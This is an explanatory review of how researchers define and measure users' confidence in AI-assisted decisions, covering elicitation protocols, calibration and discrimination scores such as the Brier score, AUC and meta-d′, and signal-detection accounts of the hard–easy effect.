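# User confidence in AI-assisted decisions: what it means, how it is measured, and whether it tracks correctness

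## What confidence in an AI-assisted decision means

When people make a decision with the help of an AI system, they usually have some sense of how likely it is to be right. A radiologist may call one mammogram normal and feel nearly certain, then call the next one suspicious and feel unsure. Researchers in psychology, medicine and human-computer interaction measure this confidence, mostly by asking for a rating with each decision. They study what affects it (the difficulty of the case, the certainty the AI displays, the user's training) and whether it is higher for right decisions than for wrong ones.

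Research on AI-assisted decisions uses "confidence" to mean several things, and one study of trainee doctors includes most of them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents read mammograms of 223 breasts. For each breast, a resident chose a category from 1 to 5 on BI-RADS, the standard reporting scale for breast images, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, the resident saw the same images with their first answer and the output of a commercial AI program, which graded each breast as no findings, low, medium or high suspicion. The resident could then keep or change the category and the confidence rating.

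The rating from the first session is *initial confidence*: how sure a user is of their own answer before seeing the AI's. The rating from the second session is *final confidence*: how sure the user is of the answer they settle on afterwards. The average rose from 3.95 to 4.16 between the two. (Nobody did a second reading without the AI, so a second look at the images may explain part of the rise.)

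*Trust* is a general belief that the AI is competent. It differs from confidence in a particular diagnosis, since a doctor may think highly of a program and still doubt what it shows for this patient. But trust can contribute to that confidence. Cîrlig and colleagues asked residents why they had changed anything, and one of the reasons residents could choose was that they trusted the AI over their initial judgment. In 325 readings the resident kept the category but changed the confidence rating, and in 83% of those the resident gave trust as the reason.

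*AI confidence* is the probability or certainty that the AI states for its own answer. The suspicion grade in the mammogram study comes close, but a grade of "no findings" doesn't show how certain the AI was. A similar problem arises in *Who Goes First?*, in which Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists an AI tool for reading X-rays of dogs. The tool displayed the likelihood that each finding was present and flagged the finding at 60% or above. A displayed 5% therefore meant high confidence that the finding was absent, while at 55% the tool's verdict was "absent" even though the likelihood slightly favoured "present".

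The remaining sense is a person's *general belief in their own skill*, which psychologists call self-efficacy. Spitzer and Holstein (2026), in *Believing vs. Achieving*, measured it in 240 online participants who had to decide, case by case, whether to classify someone's income themselves or hand the case to an AI. Participants first rated their own ability and the AI's ability in general, then rated how well suited they and the AI were to each case. Their ratings of themselves barely changed between the general question and the particular cases, but participants with no extra information about the data or the AI rated the AI about ten percentage points higher on particular cases than they had in general. A general rating is therefore a poor substitute for a case-by-case one. Even the case-by-case ratings measured perceived capability, whereas Spitzer and Holstein use "confidence" only for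 the likelihood that a specific decision is correct.

### A probability that events can check

That narrower meaning is the one to hold on to. Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, a review of research on how people judge their own thinking, uses "confidence" for a person's degree of belief that their own decision or action will succeed. For a decision with a right answer, this becomes a felt probability:

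confidence = P(the choice is correct | the choice made, the evidence available)

A doctor weighing four possible diagnoses has four probabilities in play. Confidence is only the one attached to the diagnosis the doctor picks.

Under this definition, confidence can be checked against outcomes over many decisions. A doctor who is 80% sure and turns out to be wrong may still be well calibrated, because 80% leaves room for error. But out of a hundred decisions made at 80% confidence, about eighty should be right, and if only sixty are, the doctor is overconfident. Ratings of self-efficacy and trust can't be checked this way, because marking 5 out of 7 for "I am good at this" doesn't imply a particular error rate.

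Confidence can track correctness in two ways, and a user can do well on one but badly on the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of decisions that are correct at that level. Discrimination is how well confidence separates a person's right decisions from their wrong ones. A user who decides twenty cases, states 75% confidence every time and gets fifteen right is perfectly calibrated, but because the ratings are all the same, they don't help identify which five decisions to recheck.

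Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, reviewed evidence that people's confidence in their decisions correlates with objective performance. But Fleming describes confidence as an inference from cues, some of which are misleading. For example, printing a word in a larger font makes people more confident that they will recall it but does not improve their recall.

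Checking confidence against correctness also requires knowing which answers were right, and in medicine that can be hard to establish. Cîrlig and colleagues compared residents with the consensus of two breast specialists, not with biopsy results. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked it. Members of such panels disagree with each other. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, agreement between individual radiologists on chest X-rays ranged from 0.18 for nodules to 0.51 for fractures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A doctor who is 90% sure and contradicts the panel will look overconfident even when the panel is wrong.

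### When researchers ask

The *two-stage protocol* collects both initial and final confidence. It descends from the "judge-advisor" experiments of psychology, in which one person answers, hears an advisor's opinion and may then revise. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, used it for guesses about whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each case ran as follows:

1. The participant read a profile and moved a slider left for "less" or right for "more". The distance from the middle gave the confidence, from 51% to 100%.
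2. The AI's prediction appeared, along with its confidence.
3. The participant set the slider again for the final decision.

Li and colleagues treat the first setting as confidence in the participant's own decision and the second as confidence in the joint decision of human and AI. The scale starts near 50% because the question has two possible answers. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of task in *Are You Really Sure?* and told participants that they might want to flip their prediction if they were less than 50% sure.

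"Initial" confidence here means confidence before seeing the AI's advice on the current case. By the thirtieth case, a participant has seen the AI's answers to twenty-nine others, which may have affected how sure they feel. To address this, Li and colleagues had everyone complete 40 cases alone first, which gives a baseline unaffected by the AI.

Asking people for a first answer changes how they respond to the AI's advice. Fogliato and colleagues showed the AI's output to some radiologists from the start and to others only after they had made a provisional diagnosis. Those who made a diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely revised their diagnosis. Experiments that collect a first answer may therefore understate how much advice sways users who see it immediately, as they do in many real products.

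The obvious alternative is to collect a single confidence rating after the advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors rated their confidence in their final diagnosis on a seven-point scale. Radiologists averaged 0.32 points higher when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI than when it was labeled as coming from a human. Because this design measures only final confidence, researchers can use it to compare labels or groups of doctors, but not to determine whether the advice made any one doctor more or less sure.

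Researchers can also ask users at the end how many answers they think they got right. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) give the example of a student who believes they answered five of ten quiz questions correctly when they actually answered three. They call this overestimation, and distinguish it from excessive certainty about a single answer. Unlike a vague belief in one's own skill, an estimated total is easy to check by subtracting the true number. But it doesn't show which answers the user doubted, so it can't measure discrimination, meaning whether users are more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, lists self-rated accuracy and confidence in decisions as separate measures.

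### What users do with the advice

*Reliance* is how the user acts on the AI's advice, whether by following it, adjusting towards it or rejecting it. It may not match the trust people report. In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, clinicians rated their trust in a chest X-ray tool at about 65 out of 100, and separately estimated that they had changed about 21% of their readings after consulting it. Neither number can be worked out from the other, since someone who trusts the tool completely will change nothing if it always agrees with them.

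*Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers count these in different ways. Ma and colleagues compute the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the user's final decision was also wrong. Li and colleagues compute the percentage of all tasks in which the user was right at first but ended up wrong after seeing wrong advice. Suppose the AI is wrong on five cases out of twenty. The user is wrong before and after the advice on three of them, changes a right answer to a wrong one on the fourth, and keeps a right answer on the fifth. Over-reliance is 80% by the first method and 5% by the second. The second method comes closer to measuring harm caused by the advice, but it needs an answer given before the advice, so a study that collects only a single rating afterward can't use it.

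Medical studies often report the same events without using these names. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, residents looking for fractures in children corrected a wrong first diagnosis with the AI's help in 4.1% of patients and abandoned a correct one in 1.5%.

Confidence matters because users tend to keep their own answer when they feel sure and take the AI's when they don't. The residents in the mammogram study changed their category in 23% to 27% of readings where their initial confidence was 1 or 2, and in 3.6% where it was 5. This habit is sensible as long as confidence tracks correctness. When it doesn't, Ma and colleagues explain, users who are right but unsure may give up a good answer for bad advice, and those who are wrong but sure may dismiss advice that would have helped. The AI's stated confidence can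 make matters worse, most of all when an unsure but correct user sees a wrong answer displayed with high certainty.

Users would therefore benefit from being more confident when their answers are right and less confident when they are wrong. Raising everyone's confidence by the same amount wouldn't solve the problem, because fewer people would give up right answers but more would stick with wrong ones.

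### What makes a case difficult

To test whether confidence falls on hard cases, researchers need a measure of *case difficulty* that does not depend on confidence. The most direct measure is how often people get the case wrong without help. *Global Radiomic Features from Mammography for Predicting Difficult-To-Interpret Normal Cases* scored each of 361 normal mammograms by the share of readers who had wrongly reported cancer, drawing on 537 readers in all. An error rate reflects the case alone only if the readers were unaided. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* classes a video of the gullet as difficult if more than half the examiners misjudged it, but it links some of the frequent errors to an unstable AI heatmap, so its measure of difficulty partly reflects the tool.

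Expert opinion on difficulty is easier to collect but less consistent. In *Vignette-based comparative analysis of ChatGPT and specialist treatment decisions for rheumatic patients*, raters judged the difficulty of patient descriptions, and their agreement was only 0.27, where 1 is perfect. Fogliato and colleagues did not ask for difficulty ratings and instead favoured X-rays whose findings expert readers had disagreed about.

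Other researchers ask users to rate difficulty themselves. In *An Explainable Decision Support System for Predictive Process Analytics* (2022), participants answered one question about difficulty for each task. The task they rated hardest also stood out in the accuracy results, so difficulty ratings and accuracy can agree. But it is risky to judge users' confidence against their own difficulty ratings, because "This was hard" and "I am not sure" may express the same feeling. The two ratings would then correlate almost automatically.

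Researchers can set difficulty in advance by varying image quality. In *Feasibility of AI-Denoised Ultra-Low-Dose CT*, four radiologists read hip and pelvis scans made at full and reduced radiation doses, from cases already sorted into normal, easy and hard. A lower dose makes the image noisier, which can make the same fracture harder to see.

These measures differ most on deceptive cases. A harmless patch of tissue that looks exactly like cancer in a clear image will have a high error rate, even though most readers will find it easy. When an image is noisy, however, readers can see the noise and lower their confidence accordingly. A case that is hard for people may also not be hard for the AI. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Perception of Difficulty* that researchers have mostly estimated difficulty separately for humans and AI, without comparing the two on equal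 terms.

### Who counts as experienced

*Domain experience*, meaning training or practice in the field of the decision, has just as many definitions. Some researchers define it by role, as in the X-ray study with the seven-point scale, which compared radiologists with doctors of internal and emergency medicine. Others use years of practice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* separates doctors with up to five years of clinical practice from those with eleven or more. Cîrlig and colleagues divided residents at six months of breast imaging, and their "more experienced" group had at most a year of it. Results for "experienced" readers in two papers can therefore come from people with quite different backgrounds.

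Labels such as "expert" don't always reflect years of experience. In the endoscopy study, the "non-experts" averaged 10 years of clinical practice and the experts 15. Neither the label nor the years guarantee skill. In *Explainable transfer learning ensemble AI model for lung ultrasound pneumothorax detection*, 11 experts looked for collapsed lungs, and their individual accuracy ranged from 64.6% to 93.8%. One of them caught every collapsed lung but also reported one in nearly half of the healthy cases. Job titles could not rank these doctors by skill, but a test of their unaided accuracy would have.

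Self-rating is the easiest measure of experience to collect. Spitzer and Holstein asked participants how familiar they were with classifying incomes, and the average answer was 2.5 on a six-point scale. But people who rate themselves highly on one scale may well do so on the next, so self-rated experience and confidence can rise together without any difference in skill.

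## How confidence is recorded and scored

A confidence rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't stand for a particular chance of being right, even when it concerns a single diagnosis. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for probabilities. Four formats are common, and the one researchers choose limits which scores they can calculate.

| Format | What the user enters | Entry for a pure guess between two answers |
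|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | A point from 1 to 4, 5, 6 or 7 | Not fixed |
| Half-range probability | 50% to 100% that their own answer is right | 50% |
| Full-range probability | 0% to 100% that something is true, such as "this person earns over $50,000" | 50% |
| Score estimate | How many answers they think they got right | Half the questions |

### Why a rating is not a probability

Ratings work well for comparisons within one experiment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting an AI recommendation that conflicted with the user's own answer. This result doesn't depend on what probability a point represents. In the same experiment, explanations of the AI's answer made participants more confident but no more accurate than the answer alone did. Ratings can't show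 whether these participants became overconfident or had been underconfident before, with their confidence now closer to their actual accuracy.

To get a calibration score from a 1–7 scale, a researcher has to assume how ratings convert to probabilities. The obvious conversion subtracts 1 and divides by 6, which gives values from 0 to 1. But when there are two possible answers, someone who guesses is right half the time. If guessers mark 1, this conversion gives them 0% confidence and makes them look underconfident by 50 percentage points.

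Converting the scale to 50% to 100% instead fixes that case but can change whether users in other cases count as underconfident or overconfident. Suppose users give an average rating of 4 and get 65% of cases right. The first conversion puts their confidence at 50%, so they are underconfident by 15 points. The second puts it at 75%, so they are overconfident by 10. The ratings provide no basis for choosing between the conversions, and both assume that the step from 2 to 3 represents the same increase in confidence as the step from 6 to 7.

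Adding more points to a confidence scale doesn't make ratings track accuracy more closely. In *The range of confidence scales does not affect the relationship between confidence*, Tekin and Roediger (2017) gave 96 students a memory test for words, splitting them evenly among scales of 4, 5, 20 and 100 points. When the longer scales were divided into matching segments, accuracy rose with confidence similarly on all four. Among words that students said they had seen before, they were right 83% of the time in the top quarter of the scale and 46% of the time in the bottom half. Ratings on one scale therefore convert quite well into ratings on another, but they don't convert directly into probabilities. Even the 100-point scale ran from "not confident at all" to "totally confident", so a student who typed 60 was not claiming a 60% chance of being right. Researchers also can't use the observed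 accuracy to convert ratings into probabilities, for example by counting the top quarter as 83%, because the ratings would then be perfectly calibrated by construction.

### Probabilities and estimated scores

The half-range scale suits only questions with two answers. With four possible diagnoses, a guess is right about 25% of the time, and a scale that starts at 50% would make honest guessers look overconfident.

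On a full-range scale, users can give the probability of an event without first choosing an answer. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), novices typed the probability, from 0% to 100%, that a white blood cell was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. An entry of 20% is equivalent to answering "not a blast" with 80% confidence.

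On other similar-looking sliders, a guess scores 0 instead of the 50 it would score on a half-range scale. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), participants predicted stock movements on a slider from −100 (decrease) to 100 (increase), and confidence was the distance from the middle. A setting of 60 might mean 80% sure, but this assumes, as with rating scales, that the slider is evenly spaced between a guess and certainty.

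Score estimates need no conversion, but they have their own bias. In *Possible Role of the One-half Heuristic in Overconfidence Research*, Zíka and Tracy (2025) had 120 people play rounds of rock-paper-scissors worth up to 40 points and estimate their scores. The experimenters varied the average score between 16.6, 20 and 23.3. People tended to estimate around 20, half the maximum, so they appeared to overestimate themselves when the average was 16.6 and to be well calibrated when it was 20.

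This matters for AI assistance because assistance changes scores. If everyone estimates 10 out of 20, a group that scores 8 alone and 12 with the AI will seem to go from overestimating to underestimating, even though their self-knowledge hasn't changed. But the bias can't explain every result. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises a law-test experiment in which people gained about 3 points with AI help and overestimated their scores by about 4.

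### Scoring calibration

Consider a user who decides 100 two-answer cases alone and then 100 similar cases with an AI:

| | Stated confidence | Decisions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60% | 50 | 30 |
| Unaided | 80% | 50 | 40 |
| Aided | 80% | 50 | 38 |
| Aided | 95% | 50 | 40 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 78%. *Mean overconfidence* is the simplest score:

mean overconfidence = mean confidence − share of decisions correct

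Alone, the user averages 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, so confidence minus accuracy is zero. With the AI, the user averages 87.5% confidence and 78% accuracy, which is 9.5 points of overconfidence. A negative difference would mean underconfidence.

Mean overconfidence can be zero by accident. Someone who is right 80% of the time when 60% sure, and 60% of the time when 80% sure, has a mean error of zero if the two levels are equally common, yet is wrong by 20 points at both. *Expected calibration error* prevents such cancelling. Researchers sort decisions into groups by stated confidence, usually called bins, and compute:

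expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of decisions in bin k, N is the total number of decisions, aₖ is the share correct in the bin and cₖ is its average confidence. The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by how often each confidence level occurs. Without the AI, the user's confidence matches their accuracy at both levels. With the AI, the gap is 4 points at 80% confidence and 15 points at 95%, so the error is 0.095.

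A known calibration error is often easy to correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that, for AI systems, a statistical correction can bring stated confidence into line with past accuracy. Similarly, someone who knew this user's record could remove the calibration error by reading "95%" as 80% and "80%" as 76%. But the two levels would then be only four points apart, and relabelling them cannot make them more informative about which decisions are wrong.

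### The Brier score and its three parts

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better. A wrong answer at 95% confidence scores 0.9025, a right one scores 0.0025, and any answer at 50% scores 0.25. People get the lowest expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, so the Brier score is a sensible basis for payment. Hegeman and colleagues set each participant's chance of a $4 bonus at 1 minus their Brier score.

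The score combines calibration, discrimination and accuracy, and a little algebra separates them. If everyone in bin k states the same confidence, the average penalty there is

aₖ(1 − cₖ)² + (1 − aₖ)cₖ² = (cₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ)

The first term on the right is miscalibration, and the second is the unpredictability that remains within the bin. Averaging over all bins, with a for overall accuracy, gives

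Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (nₖ / N)(cₖ − aₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ / N)(aₖ − a)²
- uncertainty = a(1 − a)

*Reliability* is squared calibration error, so a lower value is better, despite the name. *Resolution* is high when accuracy differs a lot between confidence levels. *Uncertainty* depends only on how often the user is right and is largest at 50% accuracy.

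In the example, the Brier score improves from 0.200 to 0.183. The whole improvement comes from uncertainty, which falls from 0.210 to 0.172 because the user makes fewer mistakes. Reliability and resolution both get worse, with reliability rising from 0 to 0.012 and resolution falling from 0.010 to 0.0004. A researcher who reported only the total would wrongly conclude that the user's confidence tracked correctness better than before.

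The split also depends on which event the researcher scores. Hegeman and colleagues score the event "this cell is a blast", so their resolution measures skill at the task itself, telling blasts from other cells. If half the example's cases belong to each class and the errors fall evenly on both, scoring the class instead of correctness leaves both Brier totals unchanged, but resolution now rises with the AI, from 0.050 to 0.079. Both ways of scoring are valid, but only scoring correctness shows whether confidence separates a person's right decisions from wrong ones.

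Even the right kind of resolution does not measure how useful a judge's probabilities are for a particular decision. Hegeman and colleagues describe two perfectly calibrated judges with identical resolution. One gives 50% for two thirds of cases, 0% for a sixth and 100% for a sixth. The other gives 21% for half the cases and 79% for the other half. The first judge is more useful to a doctor who treats anyone above a 25% risk, and the second to a doctor whose threshold is 50%.

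### Scoring discrimination

The standard score for discrimination is the *area under the curve* for confidence against correctness. To draw the curve, researchers choose a cut on the confidence scale and calculate two shares: how many correct decisions lie above it and how many incorrect ones do. They repeat this for every cut and plot the first share against the second. The area has a simple meaning:

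area = P(a random correct decision has higher confidence than a random incorrect one) + ½ P(they tie)

Confidence that is unrelated to correctness gives an area of 0.5, and confidence that perfectly separates correct from incorrect decisions gives 1. Without the AI, the user was 80% sure of 40 of the 70 correct decisions (57%) and 10 of the 30 incorrect ones (33%), which gives an area of 0.62. With the AI, the user was 95% sure of 40 of the 78 correct decisions (51%) and 10 of the 22 incorrect ones (45%), and the area falls to 0.53, barely above chance.

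This score depends only on the order of the ratings, so it works on a 1–7 scale without conversion, but it also counts a tiny difference as much as a large one. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives 100% to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. That person's discrimination is perfect, but their calibration is terrible, and a colleague who heard "99%" would be unlikely to recheck the response.

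*Meta-d′* (pronounced "meta-d-prime") addresses another problem, which is that people who are better at the task have more to base their confidence on. It comes from signal detection theory, which models a two-way decision as a noisy signal that falls on one side of a boundary or the other. The score d′ measures how well the person's answers separate the two kinds of case:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

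The hit rate is how often the person says "yes" when the truth is yes, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say "yes" when it is no. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. An ideal observer would base confidence on how far the signal lies from the boundary. Meta-d′ is the d′ such an observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the person gave. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the *M-ratio*, which is roughly the share of the available evidence reflected in the person's confidence. An M-ratio of 1 means the person based their confidence on all the evidence they used for the decision.

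If errors again fall evenly on both classes, the unaided user has a d′ of 1.05 and a meta-d′ of about 1.00, for an M-ratio of 0.95. With the AI, d′ rises to 1.54 while meta-d′ falls to about 0.24, for an M-ratio of 0.16.

| Score | Unaided | Aided | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 78% | higher |
| Mean overconfidence | 0 | 9.5 points | near 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.095 | lower |
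| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.183 | lower |
| Area under the curve | 0.62 | 0.53 | higher |
| Meta-d′ | 1.00 | 0.24 | higher |
| M-ratio | 0.95 | 0.16 | higher |

Papers don't all define meta-d′ the same way. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), which scores the confidence of language models, defines it as the z-score of the share of correct answers given with high confidence minus the z-score of the same share for incorrect answers. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call that quantity "type 2 d′" and advise against it because it relies on a bell-curve assumption that fails for confidence ratings. Under the 2026 definition, the unaided user's meta-d′ would be 0.61 instead of 1.00.

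### Single decisions and the shape of the error

All the scores so far describe sets of decisions. To describe single ones, Ma and colleagues sort them into a table of *confidence-correctness matching*:

| Confidence | Decision correct | Decision incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| High | Matched | Overconfident |
| Low | Underconfident | Matched |

The table helps trace how a particular piece of advice went wrong, for instance when a user who was right but unsure deferred to the AI. But it is a misleading measure of calibration. With the cutoff between low and high confidence at 70%, the table classes 30 of the unaided user's decisions as underconfident and 10 as overconfident, even though the user is perfectly calibrated. People who are 60% sure should be right more often than not, yet the table marks each of those correct decisions as a mismatch.

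The result also depends on where the line between high and low confidence is set. Ma and colleagues mention that some earlier researchers put it at the mean or median. With a fixed line at 75%, matched decisions rise from 60 unaided to 78 aided, because all the aided decisions count as high-confidence. With the line at each condition's mean, matched decisions fall from 60 to 52.

The *linear in log-odds model* describes the form that miscalibration takes. It replaces bins with a smooth curve:

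logit(actual probability) = α × logit(stated probability) + β

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Perfect calibration is α = 1 and β = 0. If α is below 1, stated probabilities are too extreme. At α = 0.3, for example, close to where the novices in the blood-cell experiment began, events called 90% likely happen about 66% of the time and those called 10% likely happen about 34% of the time. At α = 0, stated probabilities carry no information. For the probability of an event, a positive β means that the person's estimates are too low across the whole range, and a negative β means they are too high.

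Researchers can fit the same curve to people's confidence in their own answers. For the aided user, α is 0.15 and β is 0.94, so accuracy hardly changes as stated confidence rises. The curve implies 72% accuracy at a stated confidence of 50%, but this is an extrapolation because the user never stated less than 80%.

### Few decisions and arbitrary bins

Calibration error cannot be negative, so chance deviations add to it instead of averaging out to zero. A perfectly calibrated user who makes 20 decisions, five each at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% confidence, will on average have a calibration error of 0.15 by chance alone. With 40 decisions the average is 0.10, and with 400 it is about 0.03. Participants in the first experiment by Ma and colleagues made 20 decisions each, and Li and colleagues computed the error from 40 decisions per stage in four bins. Comparisons between groups with equal numbers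 of decisions are still informative because chance inflates the error in both groups, but an error of 0.10 for one person in such a study is not evidence of poor calibration.

Discrimination scores need even more data, particularly when the AI is good. At 90% accuracy, 20 decisions include about two errors, and the area under the curve depends on how sure the user felt about those two. Some combinations of confidence and correctness may never occur, and researchers then have to adjust the counts before estimating an M-ratio. *Knowing that you know that you know?* added 0.5 to every count. Even with 100 decisions per condition, the example's fall from 0.62 to 0.53 is little more than one standard error, so for a single user it could easily be chance.

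*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 discrimination scores on large sets of perceptual judgments. Scores from a person's odd- and even-numbered trials correlated at only 0.42 with 50 trials, but at 0.86 with 100. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person, and 400 for comparing individuals. *Measuring metacognitive performance* had reported poor reliability for the M-ratio at standard trial numbers, which Rahnev attributes partly to data sets that mixed different conditions. But the M-ratio's reliability from one day to another was also poor in his own results, at 0.42 with 400 trials. An experiment with 20 or 40 decisions per person can compare groups, but it can't identify which users have good insight into their errors.

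The choice of bins can also hide errors. Suppose someone makes half their decisions at 60% confidence and is right on 80% of them, and makes the other half at 80% confidence and is right on 60%. Separate bins give a calibration error of 0.20, but one wide bin containing all the decisions gives zero. Narrow bins avoid this problem but contain fewer decisions, so chance variation inflates the error. People also tend to give round numbers, which can fall on the edge between two bins. With five equal bins, an answer of 80% could belong to the fourth or the fifth. Hegeman and colleagues calculated their scores both ways and took the average.

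### Pooled users and changing accuracy

Pooling all users' decisions before scoring them gives more data per bin, but the result may not describe any individual user. If two users make the same number of decisions and always report 70% confidence, but one is right 50% of the time and the other 90%, the pooled data look perfectly calibrated.

Pooling users can also make discrimination appear when no individual user shows any. Suppose one user always says 90% and is right 90% of the time, and another always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Neither is more confident in their right decisions than in their wrong ones, so each has an area of 0.5, but the pooled area is 0.70. That figure would help a manager decide whose work to recheck, but it wouldn't help either user decide which cases to recheck. Hegeman and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each participant separately before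 averaging, though the individual scores are noisier.

Discrimination scores change with accuracy, which is the most serious problem for research on AI assistance. *The future of metacognition research* explains that the area under the curve is unaffected by how high a person's confidence is overall but depends on how well they do the task. Rahnev found that the area and meta-d′ both rose strongly as tasks became easier. For an ideal observer making unbiased two-way decisions, the area would rise from about 0.67 at 70% accuracy to 0.74 at 78%. An AI that makes users more accurate could therefore raise the area without improving their use of the evidence. In the example, the area falls by 0.09 even though accuracy rises, so the raw difference understates the loss.

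The M-ratio removes most of this dependence. Rahnev still considers it a good default, but it has limits that matter here:

- It applies only to decisions between two options, which excludes a doctor choosing among five diagnoses.
- It becomes unstable when d′ is below about 1, or roughly 69% accuracy. Participants in the experiment by Li and colleagues averaged 63.85% without the AI.
- It assumes that confidence and decision draw on the same evidence. Servajean and Servajean note that information arriving between the two can push confidence above the supposed optimum. A researcher who scored initial answers against final confidence would credit users with insight that came from the AI's advice.

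Mixing easy and hard cases inflates the M-ratio as well, because a user can score well just by noticing which cases are hard. Rahnev therefore recommends using cases of a single difficulty. The inflation is a flaw when psychologists study self-knowledge, but noticing hard cases is much of the skill a radiologist needs to decide which scans to show a colleague. Studies of AI assistance usually mix difficulties, as real work does, so discrimination scores from two conditions are comparable only when both contain a similar mix of cases.

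## What theory predicts about confidence, difficulty and AI advice

A mix of easy and hard cases affects scores, and it also affects how sure a sensible person should feel, because people often can't tell how hard a case is. Signal detection theory, which supplied d′ and meta-d′, predicts how this affects people working alone. A related calculation shows how their confidence should change when an AI agrees or disagrees with them.

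### Confidence as distance from a boundary

Participants in *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making* judged whether a briefly shown striped patch tilted left or right. The noisy signal here is the participant's impression of the tilt, so a patch that tilts slightly right sometimes looks as if it tilts left. Confidence reflects how far the impression is from the boundary between left and right, because an impression far to the right is unlikely to have come from a left-tilting patch.

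To derive predictions, let the impression x follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +m when "right" is correct and on −m when "left" is. Easy cases have a large m. If both answers are equally common and the person knows m, then

P(correct | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2m|x|))

Someone who doesn't know m has to average over the difficulties that could have produced x. Suppose half the cases are hard (m = 0.5) and half are easy (m = 2). An ideal observer, meaning someone who uses the evidence perfectly, would have these averages:

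| Case | Share correct | Mean confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, difficulty hidden | 69% | 75% | 78% | 70% |
| Easy, difficulty hidden | 98% | 92% | 92% | 62% |
| Hard, difficulty visible | 69% | 69% | 71% | 64% |
| Easy, difficulty visible | 98% | 98% | 98% | 75% |

When people don't know how difficult each case is, they are more confident in correct answers on easy cases than on hard ones, but less confident in wrong answers. An error on an easy case happens only when noise pushes a person's impression across the decision boundary, and the impression usually lands close to the boundary, where confidence is low.

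Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, showed that the prediction for wrong answers reverses when people can tell how hard each case is. In their example, a driver looking at a traffic light through heavy rain is cautious partly because of the rain. In clear weather, the same driver has good reason to trust even a faint impression, including when it happens to be wrong.

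Experiments with moving dots have found both patterns. In *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions*, 28 people's ratings followed the pattern for hidden difficulty. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* reports that confidence in errors rose as the motion became clearer, and suggests this is because people decide faster when motion is clear and feel surer of fast decisions.

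### The hard–easy effect

When the ideal observer doesn't know how hard each case is, it is right 83% of the time and 83% confident on average. But a researcher who sorts the cases by difficulty will find that it is 6 points overconfident on the hard ones and 6 points underconfident on the easy ones, a pattern called the *hard–easy effect*. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014), in *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making*, trace the effect to information about difficulty that the researcher has and the person deciding lacks.

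Real people show the effect too, including nurses making clinical judgments in *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*. In early studies with two-answer general-knowledge questions, people were overconfident on sets where they answered fewer than about 75% of the questions correctly and underconfident on easier sets. Many psychologists attributed this to biased thinking, such as searching memory only for evidence that supports the chosen answer.

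Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that much of the effect is a statistical artefact, with three sources:

- **The ends of the scale.** On a scale from 50% to 100%, a person who feels certain can only slip downward when choosing a number, and a person who is guessing can only slip upward. Random slips therefore lower confidence on easy questions and raise it on hard ones.
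- **Luck that counts twice.** Suppose someone takes four tests with 75% confidence and true knowledge of 75%, but by luck scores 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. The tests with low scores look hard, and the same bad luck makes the person look overconfident on them.
- **Regression.** Confidence and accuracy are only loosely related, so tests with unusually low accuracy tend to have less unusual confidence.

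When Juslin and colleagues controlled for the first two in a review of general-knowledge studies, the effect almost disappeared.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when the effect appears across a set of tests:

correlation between confidence and accuracy × spread of confidence < spread of accuracy

A student who enters random ratings has a correlation of zero and always meets this condition. But a perfectly calibrated person nearly always meets it too, because luck makes their scores vary more than their confidence. The hard–easy effect therefore can't show that people's thinking is biased.

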